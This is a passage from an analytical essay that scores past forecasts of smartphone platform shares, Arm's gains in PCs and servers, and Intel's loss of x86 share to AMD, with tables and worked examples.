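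| Share of smartphones sold | Gartner's 2010 forecast for 2014 | Outcome, 2014 | IDC's 2011 forecast for 2015 | Gartner's 2011 forecast for 2015 | Outcome, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 30.2% | 0.5% at most | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% at most |
| Android | 29.6% | 80.7% | 45.4% | 48.8% | about 82% |
| Apple's iOS | 14.9% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.2% | about 16% |
| BlackBerry | 11.7% | 0.6% | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
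| Windows | 3.9% | 2.8% | 20.9% | 19.5% | about 2% |

The choice of research firm hardly matters here. IDC's own count for 2014 put Android at 81.5% of the smartphone market and Windows Phone at 2.7%, according to Display Daily's *Android 2014 share eclipses total 2013 smartphone market*.

IDC and Gartner forecast Apple's share well and were right in 2011 that Symbian would vanish, though Nokia had already said it would drop Symbian. Their largest mistake was to assume that Nokia's customers would follow the company to Windows Phone. IDC expected Symbian to have 20.9% of sales in 2011 and Windows Phone to have the same share in 2015. The exact match may be chance, but Gartner's figures were nearly as close, at 19.2% and 19.5%. Gartner said in its release that it had raised its forecast for Windows "solely by virtue of Microsoft's alliance with Nokia", according to MacDailyNews' *Gartner*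 (2011). With more than a billion smartphones expected in 2015, Gartner's share implied about 200 million Windows phones, but Microsoft and its partners sold about 27 million.

Gartner also expected Android's share to reach 49% in 2012 and then stop growing, because Windows phones would take the sales that Android would otherwise have gained. Yet in the same release its analysts correctly wrote that Android's greatest opportunity was in cheap and mid-priced phones, above all in emerging markets, a business that Nokia was supposed to hold.

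The 2010 forecast for Windows was much more accurate than the revised one. Gartner expected 34.5 million Windows phones in 2014, and the count was 35.1 million. Windows had a somewhat smaller share than forecast because the whole market was 42% larger than expected. Gartner had expected Windows to finish sixth, but it finished third because Symbian, BlackBerry and others collapsed.

In June 2011 IDC repeated its forecast on the condition that Nokia's move to Windows Phone "goes smoothly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). IDC could therefore say that its condition had not been met, but customers mainly needed it to forecast whether the move would go smoothly. An anonymous reader at MacDailyNews, a site for Apple enthusiasts, guessed that Windows would drag Nokia down and that Asian makers using versions of Android would take its customers. That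 is roughly what happened, though at least one guess is likely to be right when many readers comment.

Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business in the spring of 2014. Redmond Channel Partner (2015) reported that IDC thought Windows 10 might bring Windows back to expensive phones. Instead, Windows phones' share of the smartphone market fell from 2.5% in the first quarter of 2015 to 0.7% a year later, according to Gartner (2016).

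### Why a phone lead was easier to lose

The smartphone market grew about sevenfold between 2009 and 2014, from 172 million phones a year to 1.24 billion. Keeping all its existing customers would not have protected Nokia. Sales of Symbian phones were 81 million in 2009, and the same number would have been 6.5% of the market in 2014. Most buyers in 2014 were choosing their first or second smartphone and owned few or no smartphone apps. PC sales were roughly flat in those years, so most PC buyers were replacing a machine and already owned PC programs.

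Phones also wear out or go out of fashion sooner than PCs. Fortune assumed an average life of two years in its 2010 estimate of Android's growth, whereas a company might keep a PC for five. Suppose that a leader starts with half of all users, only 40% of its customers buy from it again, and it wins none from rivals. Its share would fall to 8% after four years if it sold phones that last two years, but only to 20% after five years if it sold PCs that last five. The same level of dissatisfaction can therefore bring down a phone leader much faster.

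Smartphone owners also had little software to carry over when they switched. Before Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, most had contacts, photographs and perhaps a few small programs. Leaving Symbian meant copying an address book, which was far less work than rewriting a bank's accounts system to leave the mainframe.

Bresnahan and Greenstein use the BlackBerry to show how much the product itself then changed. BlackBerry phones had a keyboard and a small screen, used little data, protected their owners' email and relied on close cooperation with phone companies. The iPhone had a large colour touchscreen, showed full web pages and used a lot of data, and Apple was often at odds with the phone companies. Research in Motion, BlackBerry's maker, had able managers, opened its own app store and brought out new kinds of phones, which customers tried. Bresnahan and Greenstein think its fall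 was not inevitable. But its reputation for serving corporate technology departments, and its commitments to the developers who did the same, made it hard to win over developers of consumer apps.

Nokia struggled partly because Android gave every other phone maker a good operating system that they didn't have to write themselves. Google let makers alter Android and let developers sell apps wherever they liked, while Apple approved each app and took part of the revenue. According to Bresnahan and Greenstein, Google's loose control caused some incompatibility between phones but also allowed a lot of customisation. Google saved time by buying Android instead of building an operating system from scratch, and they think this mattered because a later entrant might have found Apple too far ahead to catch. Samsung and its competitors could then sell phones at every price, including the low prices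 at which Gartner had expected Nokia's sales volume to protect it.

As owners acquired more apps, purchases and message histories, switching between Android and the iPhone became more of a nuisance. Android and iOS have shared nearly the whole market ever since. A forecaster who concluded from Nokia that phone platforms never last would have been wrong from about 2012. Makers of Android phones have had less protection, because customers can switch between them and keep the same apps. Gartner noted that the more established makers of expensive phones were struggling to build brand loyalty.

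### How Arm got its volume, and why Intel did not

Nearly all of these phones, from Nokia's to the iPhone, used Arm processors. Chip makers that license Arm's designs pay a fee and then a royalty on each chip. Many firms therefore shared the cost of developing one platform, whereas each RISC maker of the 1990s had paid to develop its own. Arm's designs also used little power, which mattered more in a phone than the ability to run old PC software.

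Intel had a chance to supply the chip for the first iPhone but turned it down. Paul Otellini, who ran Intel at the time, said in a 2013 interview that Apple had offered a fixed price below Intel's forecast of what the chip would cost to make. He said the cost forecast had been wrong and the volume turned out to be 100 times what anyone had thought.

Suppose a chip costs $300 million to design and $8 to make. The total cost per chip is $68 in a run of five million and $8.60 in a run of 500 million. A manager who expects the smaller run will refuse a price of $15 because it would lose money at that volume. At the larger volume, the same price earns a profit of more than $3 billion.

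This is Otellini's own account, and the refusal may have hurt Intel less than he implied. Apple bought a chip design company in 2008 and began using its own processor designs in its phones in 2010, so Intel might have lost the contract within a few years anyway. Intel also sold its own line of Arm phone chips to Marvell in 2006. It later tried to sell x86 chips for phones and tablets, lost more than $4 billion in its mobile division in 2014 and gave up on phones in 2016.

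Phone makers bought about four times as many processors in 2014 as PC makers did. In the 1990s PC sales volume had paid for the engineering that kept x86 ahead of RISC, and phone sales did the same for Arm. In 2013 James Hamilton, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, used this argument to persuade the company to design its own chips. The Next Platform, a publication about data centres, quoted him in 2022 as saying that Arm's phone volumes would fund the research needed for great server processors. His rule of thumb was that whatever happens in phones happens in servers five to ten years later. Phones were another case of indirect entry, like the minicomputer and the PC.

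Manners (2010), in *Can ARM Kill Intel?*, recalled that Robin Saxby, Arm's first chief executive, said around 1990 that Arm would be bigger than Intel. This forecast is almost impossible to score because "bigger" could refer to several measures. By number of chips sold, Saxby was right long ago, since Arm's customers sell many billions a year. Arm passed Intel in stock market value in 2024, but its revenue is still a small fraction of Intel's. Manners also recalled that in the mid-1980s Andy Grove of Intel used to explain that the existing stock of x86 software would make the 386 the dominant processor. Grove's forecast was specific about the market and the product, and it came true.

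### Arm in PCs: the forecasts of 2011 and 2024

Microsoft announced in January 2011 that the next version of Windows would run on Arm. Later that year IDC forecast that 13% of PCs would have Arm processors in 2015, and the research firm IHS iSuppli forecast the same for nearly 23% of notebooks. Windows RT, which Microsoft released in 2012, was supposed to make this happen. It looked like ordinary Windows but could not run existing Windows programs. Microsoft wrote off $900 million of unsold Surface RT tablets in 2013, and in 2015 nearly all PCs still had x86 processors. IDC did not count tablets as PCs. If it had, Arm's share would have been well above 13%.

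Arm eventually reached that share. Mercury Research put Arm at 13.6% of processors for PCs and similar machines in the third quarter of 2025, according to heise online's *AMD takes further x86 market share from Intel*. IDC's forecast was therefore about ten years early, and IDC had expected different machines. Apple made most of the Arm machines, and some of the rest were Chromebooks, inexpensive laptops that run Google's software.

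In June 2024, Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, told Reuters that Arm's share of Windows PCs could be better than 50% within five years. TechPowerUp's *Nightmare Fuel for Intel* reported this in its headline as a prediction that Arm would take over half the market by 2029. Haas has an obvious interest in the outcome, but his forecast is more specific than most in this field because it gives a market, a threshold and a date.

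Arm's share of Windows PCs is hard to measure because Mercury does not publish a separate figure for it. Mercury also cautions that its Arm estimates may have a larger error than its x86 ones, according to CRN's *'Surge' In Nvidia Grace CPUs Contributes To Record Arm Market Share Estimate*. A rough upper limit can still be calculated. IDC gave Apple about 9% of PCs in the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting that from Arm's 13.6% share in Mercury's estimate leaves less than five points for Chromebooks and Windows machines together. Even if all of those machines had run Windows, Arm would have had only about 5% of the computers that Apple did not make. This is approximate because Mercury counts processors and IDC counts finished PCs.

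Going from 5% to more than 50% in four years would require the share to grow by nearly 80% every year, which is very unlikely. In *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*, TweakTown expects Arm's numbers to rise because of Nvidia's entry into PCs with RTX Spark and Apple's MacBook Neo, but only Nvidia's machines would count towards Haas's forecast. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 will need to subtract Macs from any headline figure for "Arm in PCs", which will include them.

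Counting only PCs with a built-in AI processor makes Arm look even stronger. Intel had 56% of this market in 2025, and Apple was second, ahead of AMD, with 24% of desktops and 20% of notebooks, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026). Every new Mac has such a processor and many cheap Windows PCs do not, so Apple's share of this market is about twice its share of all PCs.

### Why Apple could switch and Windows makers could not follow quickly

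Apple announced in June 2020 that it would move its Macs from Intel's processors to Arm chips of its own design, and it finished in three years. It had already changed instruction sets twice, from Motorola's chips to PowerPC in 1994 and from PowerPC to Intel in 2006. Each time it controlled the computer, the operating system and the main programming tools, so it could set a date and stop selling the old machines. Software publishers that wanted to keep selling to Mac owners had to produce Arm versions.

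Apple had also dropped support for much of the Mac's oldest software before the switch, by releasing a version of macOS in 2019 that no longer ran 32-bit programs. Its Rosetta 2 translator ran most of what remained, usually at a good speed, because the new chips were much faster than the ones they replaced. Sales of the iPhone had already paid for much of the chip design. Mac owners used few specialised business programs and did not expect to play many games.

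Microsoft controls Windows but does not make most Windows PCs or their processors. HP, Lenovo and Dell can sell Arm models, but they still sell x86 models too, and Intel and AMD keep improving the x86 chips. A software publisher can therefore ignore Arm and still reach almost every Windows customer. A buyer with an old accounting program, an unusual printer or a collection of games takes a risk by choosing Arm instead of x86. Microsoft's software for running x86 programs on Arm has improved a great deal since Windows RT, but Microsoft cannot drop support for old software as Apple did, because many customers choose Windows for that support. In 2024 PC makers also used Snapdragon X, Qualcomm's new Arm chip, mostly in more expensive laptops, which could not quickly reach half of all sales.

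IBM could schedule a change across the whole System/360 family in the 1960s, and Apple could do the same with its computers in 2020. Several companies have shared control of the Windows PC since the 1980s, which makes a move away from x86 much slower.

### Arm in servers: the targets and the count

Arm has been forecasting its own success in servers for over a decade. In the mid-2010s it aimed for 20% of the market by 2020, and soon raised the target to 25%. Instead, x86 peaked in 2019 with 99% of server shipments and 93% of revenue, according to IDC figures reported by The Next Platform. Arm and all other instruction sets shared the remaining 1% of shipments.

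TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, estimates that Arm's share of server processors barely passed 10% in 2025 and has passed 20% in 2026 (蘇, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖*). Arm reached its first target for 2020 about six years late. TrendForce expects a 30% share in 2027, which would mean Arm reached the 25% target about seven years late.

Mercury estimated that Arm had 11.9% of all PC and server processors in the first quarter of 2025, its first double-digit share, and attributed much of the gain to Grace, the Arm processor that Nvidia sells alongside its AI chips, according to CRN. Arm server shipments nearly doubled over the following year, TweakTown reported. In November 2026, Lilly said Arm was still advancing into markets that x86 used to dominate.

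In the spring of 2025 an Arm executive, Mohamed Awad, told Reuters that Arm would have half of the market for data centre processors by the end of the year. By TrendForce's count, it had about a fifth of the market. In June 2026 Arm announced that it had passed 50%, but only of the hyperscale market, meaning the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run the largest data centres (Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). The two figures are compatible. If these companies buy about two-fifths of all server processors and few others buy Arm, half of their purchases would be about 20% of the whole market.

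Revenue is a third measure of Arm's share. In the first quarter of 2026, Arm servers brought in more than 45% of all server revenue, according to IDC figures in Shilov (2026), *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*. Much of that money paid for the AI chips in those servers rather than their Arm processors. For example, if makers sell 90 x86 servers at $10,000 each and 10 Arm servers full of AI chips at $80,000 each, Arm has 10% of the servers and 47% of the revenue, even if each Arm processor costs less than an x86 one.

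Most Arm server chips are also not for sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft put their Graviton, Axion and Cobalt chips in their own data centres and rent out time on them. These companies can recompile their own programs to run on Arm, as Google has been doing, and they buy enough servers to spread the cost of designing a chip. AWS told customers that Graviton did the same work for 30% to 40% less than x86, and by 2022, 48 of its 50 biggest customers used it, according to The Next Platform.

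A company that buys servers for its own building has fewer reasons to switch and fewer chips to choose from. Intel and AMD sold just under 20 million of their main server processors in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Arm's $2 billion in AGI CPU sales are still not enough*. In 2026 Arm began selling a finished server chip, the AGI CPU, with Meta as an early customer. Tom's Hardware expects the chip to stay below 5% of the processors sold on the open market, even with $2 billion of demand over two years.

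The Next Platform predicted this division in 2022. It said Arm would "very quickly" become the first choice for new work in the cloud unless Intel cut its prices sharply, while old Windows Server programs would stay on x86, which would become something like the mainframe. The forecast for new work has held up fairly well, given Arm's announcement four years later, though "very quickly" is too vague to score. The forecast for old programs looks right so far. The publication promised to check its forecasts in 2032.

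Arm's gains in 2026 are also partly due to shortages of x86 chips. According to TrendForce, Intel delayed a new server chip because of manufacturing problems and could not fill all its orders for older ones, while limited capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held AMD back. Some customers who switched to Arm this year may return to x86 when supplies improve, which could make the forecast of 30% too high.

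The x86 makers could lose share of the server market and still sell more processors. TrendForce expects shipments of server processors of all kinds to rise 31% in 2026 and more than 40% in 2027, because AI services need more ordinary processors alongside their AI chips. At those rates, the industry would sell about 183 server processors in 2027 for every 100 it sold in 2025. If x86's share fell from 90% to 70% over those two years, x86 sales would rise from 90 to 128, or about 40%.

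| Forecast | Target | Position by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2011: PCs | 13% in 2015 | 13.6% in 2025, mostly Macs | right direction, ten years early |
| IHS iSuppli, 2011: notebooks | 23% in 2015 | very few Arm notebooks in 2015 | wrong on the date |
| Haas, 2024: Windows PCs | could pass 50% by 2029 | about 5% at most in 2025 | open, very unlikely |
| Arm, mid-2010s: servers | 20%, later 25%, by 2020 | over 20% in 2026 | right direction, six years early or more |
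| Arm, 2025: data centre processors | 50% by the end of 2025 | just over 10% in 2025 | wrong, except perhaps for the largest cloud firms |
| TrendForce, 2026: servers | 30% in 2027 | over 20% in 2026 | open, plausible |
| Counterpoint Research, 2026: main processors in custom AI servers | 90% by 2029 | – | open |

In September 2010 IDC did not expect Android to pass Symbian by 2014, but Android did so within four months. In 2011 IDC expected Arm to reach 13% of PCs in four years, but that took about fourteen. IDC was right that Android would grow quickly and that Arm would gain share, but it misjudged the timing, which depended on whether buyers already had programs they could lose by switching. Most people who bought a smartphone in 2012 were new to the market and had none, while almost everyone who bought a PC already had many.

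The same question helps in judging the forecasts that are still open. Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026) forecasts that Arm will reach that share by 2029 in servers built around custom AI chips. The forecast is bold, but these servers have few buyers, who write their own software and are filling new data centres, so they could change as quickly as phone buyers did. Haas's forecast depends on hundreds of millions of people and companies with old Windows programs, who can still buy another x86 machine.

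## Intel's loss of share to AMD, 2003 to 2026

Unlike Arm, which wins customers by drawing them to another platform, AMD sells x86 chips, so buyers can switch from Intel and keep all their programs. The switching costs that protected x86 from RISC have therefore done little to protect Intel from AMD. Intel has relied on better chips, better factories and larger volume, and several competition authorities concluded that it also paid computer makers to avoid AMD. AMD has had two long runs of share gains. Intel reversed much of the first within one quarter after it peaked. The second began in 2017 and was continuing in servers in autumn 2026.

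### AMD's first rise and its reversal

At the end of 2003 AMD had 14.7% of the x86 market, its lowest share in two years, according to Mercury Research figures reported in *AMD's Processor Share Climbs* (Hachman, 2005). Its main hope was the Opteron, a 64-bit x86 server chip that went on sale in April 2003. *Hammer*, a press article from shortly before the launch, reported that AMD had paid IBM almost $46 million to help fix a manufacturing problem, and that Microsoft would ship a 64-bit Windows for Opteron servers before the chip came out. Microsoft shipped it late, but this did AMD little harm because customers could keep running their old programs.

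AMD's measure of success for Opteron was 10% of the x86 server market, according to TechSpot's *Opteron processor holding 10 percent of the x86 server market?*. AMD passed that mark in the second quarter of 2005, when its share rose from 7.4% to 11.2%, according to Network Computing's *AMD Server Market Share Increases 50 Percent* (2005). A year later AMD cited a Mercury figure of 25.9%, according to eWeek's *AMD Intel Brace for Third Quarter Showdown*.

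Intel helped AMD by choosing a poor design for its Pentium 4 chips. The design, called NetBurst, split each instruction into many short steps so that the clock could run very fast. Fast clocks produce heat, which became a serious problem once chip makers began putting two processor cores on one chip. Internet News' *AMD's Market Share Zooms in Q4* reported that Merrill Lynch thought Intel was "crippled in the high-end desktop market".

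The table gives Mercury's unit shares as the trade press published them at the time.

| Quarter | Intel | AMD | AMD, servers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2003 | 83.7% | 14.7% | – |
| Q4 2004 | 82.2% | 16.6% | – |
| Q4 2005 | – | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Q2 2006 | 72.9% | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| Q4 2006 | 74.4% | 25.3% | – |
| Q1 2007 | 80.5% | 18.7% | – |
| Q2 2007 | 76.3% | 22.9% | – |
| Q1 2008 | 78.5% | 20.6% | – |
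| Q4 2010 | 81% | – | – |

AMD's share rose almost nine points between the end of 2004 and the end of 2006, to a record, then fell more than six points in the first quarter of 2007. Extending the 2004 to 2006 trend would have given a forecast of about 34% by the end of 2008. Intel had launched its Core 2 chips in the summer of 2006, and they were faster and cooler than the Pentium 4. It also cut its prices. AMD responded with a four-core server chip late in 2007, but a flaw held up shipments. By then AMD was short of money after buying the graphics chip maker ATI for $5.4 billion.

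*Mercury Research* (Ferguson, 2007) recorded a partial rebound for AMD, but *Intel Weathers First Quarter Downturn* (Ferguson, 2008) reported that AMD was losing share again by 2008. *Intel Continues to Dominate Stable x86 Chip Market* (Burt, 2011) reported that Intel had held about 81% of the market for more than a year. AMD did much worse in servers than in PCs, and its share of the server market fell from a quarter in 2006 to 1% or 2% in 2018.

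AMD's unit share had also been growing faster than its revenue share. In the second quarter of 2006 it had 22% of units and 18% of revenue, against Intel's 73% and 81%, according to International Business Times' *AMD Market Share Increases in Midst of Competition*. AMD's average chip therefore sold for about a quarter less than Intel's. *Intel Gains Back Market Share from AMD* (Ferguson, 2007) reported that the research firm iSuppli gave AMD only about 11% of the microprocessor market in the first quarter of 2007, while Mercury gave it 18.7%. iSuppli was probably counting revenue, which would make AMD's position look worse during a price war.

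### What the rebates did

Intel's conduct may also have limited AMD's first rise. In 2005 Japan's Fair Trade Commission concluded that Intel had paid five PC makers on conditions such as buying 90% or all of their processors from Intel. Intel accepted the commission's order but not its findings. South Korea fined Intel about $25 million in 2008. The European Commission fined it €1.06 billion in 2009, then a record, for conduct between 2002 and 2007. It found that Intel had given Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo rebates conditional on buying all or most of certain processors from Intel, and had paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay or cancel particular AMD machines.

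A company can use a rebate to shut out a rival without selling any chip below cost. Suppose a PC maker needs 100 chips at $100 each. Its customers insist on Intel for 80 of them, so AMD can compete only for the other 20. Intel offers $8 back on every chip if the maker buys at least 95 from Intel. Buying all 100 from Intel then costs $9,200. If the maker buys 20 from AMD instead, it loses the rebate and pays Intel $8,000 for the other 80, so it saves money only if AMD charges less than $1,200 for the 20, or $60 each. Intel's average price with the rebate is $92. If AMD could compete for 40 chips, it would only have to charge less than $80 each.

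The European Commission described a real case of this. AMD offered a computer maker a million free processors, but the maker took only 160,000 because accepting them all would have meant losing Intel's rebate on many millions of other processors.

In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the European Commission's finding on Intel's rebates because the Commission had made errors in showing that they could shut out an equally efficient rival. One of the errors concerned the size of the share that AMD could compete for. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The finding that Intel had made payments to delay or cancel AMD machines remained in force. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for those payments in 2023, and the General Court cut it to about €237 million in December 2025. Intel had also paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle their private disputes.

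The best evidence of how much Intel's payments mattered comes from Dell, which sold only machines with Intel chips until 2006. In 2010 the SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that Intel's payments for exclusivity had made up 38% of Dell's operating income in its 2006 financial year and 76% in one quarter soon afterwards. Dell paid $100 million to settle without admitting this. When Dell began buying AMD chips, AMD's share reached its record of 25.3%, and CRN's *AMD Chips Away At Intel Market Share* listed Dell's orders as one of the causes.

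Dell's orders did not stop AMD's collapse, and AMD stayed weak for years after the period the Commission investigated. Intel's payments cannot explain that, but they may have hurt AMD earlier by keeping sales from it when its chips were better and it needed the profit to pay for new designs and factories. Nobody has measured that effect. Either way, a forecaster in 2005 who compared only the chips would have been too optimistic about AMD.

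### How Intel lost its manufacturing lead

For decades Intel usually moved to each new generation of chip manufacturing before anyone else. The industry names these generations in nanometres, although the numbers stopped matching any physical measurement long ago. Each generation roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, which gives designers room for more cores or lets the same chip cost less and use less power.

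Intel set a more ambitious target for its 10-nanometre process, trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same space. Factories print a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer with light, and the wavelength Intel used was too long to print the finest lines in one exposure. It had to print some layers in several passes, each aligned precisely with the last. In 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that some layers needed as many as five or six. Each extra pass adds a chance of failure. If each critical step succeeds on 99% of chips, 20 steps leave 82% of the chips working, and 40 steps leave 67%.

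Intel had also tied its new processor designs to the new process, so the delay to the process held up the designs. In 2020 it was still selling desktop chips based on a 2015 core.

Meanwhile the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, was serving a market of more than a billion phones a year. Apple and other phone chip designers paid for each new generation of its manufacturing process, and the steady flow of wafers helped its engineers find and remove defects. Phones gave TSMC the same advantage over Intel that PCs had once given Intel over the makers of RISC chips. In the spring of 2018, TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre process, which was about as dense as Intel's 10-nanometre process.

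AMD could use TSMC because it no longer had its own factories. It had spun them off as GlobalFoundries in 2009, when it was short of money, and few people would have called that an advantage then. When GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre manufacturing process in 2018, AMD moved its leading products to TSMC.

AMD also changed how it built large processors. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a speck of dust can ruin it, so large dies fail more often than small ones. AMD's first Epyc server processor, in 2017, joined four dies of 213 square millimetres in one package. AMD calculated that a single die doing the same job would have measured 777 square millimetres. Suppose a wafer has 70,000 square millimetres of usable area and one fatal defect per 1,000 square millimetres. A standard formula gives the share of dies without a defect as e^(−die area × defect density).

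| | One large die | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 777 mm² | 213 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer | 90 | 328 |
| Dies without a defect | 46% | 81% |
| Finished processors per wafer | 41 | 66 |

AMD got about 60% more processors from the same silicon in this example, and its own estimate of the saving was similar. In 2019 it went further and had TSMC make only the small dies that held the cores, while GlobalFoundries made the part that connected them to memory on an older, cheaper process. AMD also used the same core dies in its desktop chips. In a 2017 presentation, Intel dismissed the first Epyc as four "glued-together" desktop dies. Intel later adopted multi-die server processors itself, and by 2024 it was having TSMC make the main parts of some of its PC chips.

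### Forecasts about Intel since 2014

In the mid-2010s there was little reason to expect AMD to recover. Its stock price fell below $2 in 2015, and it had almost disappeared from servers. Most people who expected trouble for Intel thought it would come from Arm. In January 2016 a technology columnist wrote that Intel would survive but would very probably stop mattering, and that it would be a much smaller company within a few years if it did not make Arm chips again.

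Intel's revenue rose instead, from $55 billion in 2015 to $79 billion in 2021. It then fell to $53 billion in 2024, when Intel also made a net loss of nearly $19 billion, and in 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10%. The columnist was therefore wrong about the next few years but closer to right about the next eight. However, he misjudged where much of the danger would come from, since Intel also lost a great deal of business to AMD, another maker of x86 chips.

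| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 2012: 10 nm production in 2015 | volume production in 2019 | four years late |
| Intel, July 2015: 10 nm products in the second half of 2017 | the same | two years late |
| Columnist, January 2016: Intel will probably stop mattering | record revenue in 2021, heavy losses in 2024 | wrong on the date |
| Intel, March 2017: its 10 nm process will be a generation ahead of rivals' 10 nm | denser, but TSMC was selling 7 nm by then | right on paper |
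| Krzanich, June 2018: Intel must keep AMD from reaching 15–20% of servers | AMD passed 15% in 2022 and 20% in 2023 | held for four years |
| AMD, 2018–19: at least 10% of servers by mid-2020 | 5.8% by Mercury's count, over 10% by AMD's | depends on the count |
| Intel, May 2019: 7 nm in 2021 | first product in December 2023 | two years late |
| Rolland, 2020: Intel cannot catch TSMC for at least five years | Intel still depended on TSMC in 2025 | right |
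| Gelsinger, September 2022: Intel will regain server share from late 2025 and 2026 | it lost more than seven points in the year to Q3 2026 | wrong so far |

Intel's own schedules were the worst of these forecasts, although Intel knew more about its factories than anyone. Its 10- and 7-nanometre processes took about twice as long as it had said they would. In April 2018 it correctly forecast that volume production at 10 nanometres would come in 2019, but that was only a year ahead. Customers and investors who believed the earlier dates would have expected AMD's opportunity to end soon.

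Romit Shah, an analyst at the broker Nomura Instinet, reported Krzanich's remark after meeting him. Krzanich expected to lose some server share and saw his task as limiting the loss. This was a reasonable short-term forecast with a threshold but no date. AMD's own target had both, but there was still disagreement over whether AMD had met it. AMD declared in July 2020 that it had reached 10%, based on an IDC market estimate that left out many chips for networking and storage equipment. Mercury, which included those chips, put AMD's share at little more than half that.

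Christopher Rolland, of the broker Susquehanna, gave a time period for his forecast, which is unusual for an analyst. Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, told investors in 2022 that AMD had too much momentum and that Intel would keep losing server share for some time. He was right about servers. Earlier that year he had said, without naming a measure, that AMD was in Intel's rear-view mirror in PCs and would never again be in front. AMD's share of PC processors has since grown considerably, but Intel still sells more than twice as many.

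From 2014 to 2026, the simple forecast that Intel would have the largest share of x86 processors the following year was correct every time, even though Intel lost a third of the server market.

### AMD's second rise, quarter by quarter

AMD launched its Ryzen PC chips and Epyc server chips in 2017. Khan reports in *Intel Server & Client CPU Market Share Has Seen A Huge Drop* that Intel still had 97% of x86 server processors by both units and revenue in 2019, but only 72% of units and 61% of revenue by the third quarter of 2025. The early figures were a poor guide to the later ones because large customers test a new server processor for a long time before they buy it in quantity. In PCs, Intel regained some share with new designs from late 2021, then lost it after a fault damaged some of its desktop chips.

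The next table shows Mercury's counts of AMD's unit share. The figures come from heise online's *Processors*, Tom's Hardware, Martin, Lilly's *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (2026) and Olšan's *Intel zastavil rozjezd AMD, v jediném čtvrtletí získal 5 % trhu*.

| Quarter | Servers | Desktops | Laptops | PCs and servers | With console and embedded chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
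| Q4 2024 | 25.7% | 26.9% | 23.8% | – | 25.6% |
| Q3 2025 | 27.8% | 33.6% | 21.9% | 25.6% | 30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8% | 36.4% | 26.0% | – | 31.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 33.2% | 28.3% | – | 32.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 34.5% | 34.9% | 28.9% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 35.5% | 29.9% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 33.9% |

AMD's server share rose in every quarter shown, but its desktop share swung widely and dropped five points in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reported that this was enough to give Intel its first overall gain since the second quarter of 2025. Mercury suspects that Intel had spare factory capacity for desktop chips because demand for laptop chips was weak, though it says the causes are hard to pin down (Schräer 2026, *Desktop-CPUs*). AMD also relies more on buyers of gaming PCs, and high prices for memory and graphics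 cards have put many of them off. Mercury counts shipments from the chip makers, so a large delivery can lift a firm's share before anyone has bought the computers.

According to Olšan, when PC sales slumped in 2022, computer makers with full warehouses cut their orders from AMD much more than those from Intel, perhaps to stay on good terms with their main supplier. Olšan calls a repeat only speculation, but the conditions for one exist. Lilly reports that Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, said both firms' results pointed to a fall of more than 20% in PC processors in the fourth quarter. Intel's finance chief expects the slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026).

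Jon Peddie Research, which makes its own count, put AMD's share of server units in the third quarter at 34.1%, 1.4 points below Mercury's figure. Each figure was the highest that firm had recorded for AMD. A change of about a point in a single quarter means little in either firm's data.

### Whether 2026 was really a 31-year low

McCarron confirmed to Martin that Intel's 69.3% in the second quarter of 2026 was a 31-year low, and older reports agree. Intel's share fell from about 90% to below 80% during 1998, according to Slater (1998), a review of the year in *Microprocessor Report*. The lowest published quarter between then and 2025 seems to be spring 2006, at 72.9%. McCarron told CRN that Intel's 74.4% at the end of 2006 was its lowest share since late 1995. That is hard to reconcile with the 72.9%, which Mercury may have revised, but it also implies that Intel's share did not fall below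 70% between late 1995 and the end of 2006. By Olšan's figures, Intel was still just under 70% in the third quarter of 2026, at 69.9%.

Intel's 2026 share is not a record low if consoles and embedded equipment are included, because on that count its share was lower in early 2023 than in any quarter of 2026 so far. TechPowerUp reported Mercury figures of 72.3% for Intel in the first quarter of 2022 and 65.4% a year later, which appear to include console and embedded chips. AMD has supplied the processors for Sony's PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox since 2013, so a good year for consoles reduces Intel's share even if it loses no PC or server customers. The count without consoles and embedded equipment is better for judging whether Intel is losing its own customers.

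### Share, rank and importance

Intel's share of x86 processors fell from about 81% in 2011 to 70% in 2026, and its share in servers fell from 97% to 64.5% in seven and a half years.

It has not lost its rank in x86, but it is close to doing so in the most valuable part of the market. Intel counts many small processors for networking and storage equipment as server chips, while AMD reports its equivalents elsewhere. If one compares only the two firms' main server processors, Epyc and Xeon SP, AMD had 46.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Martin, up 9.2 points in a year. At that pace AMD would pass Intel around the end of 2026. AMD's fall in early 2007 is a reason not to treat the date as settled, though AMD is in a stronger position now. In 2006 it sold cheaper chips than Intel, whereas in early 2026 its average server chip sold for about 1.7 times as much. (Much of that premium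 comes from Intel's small chips, and it shrinks a good deal in a comparison of the main processors alone.)

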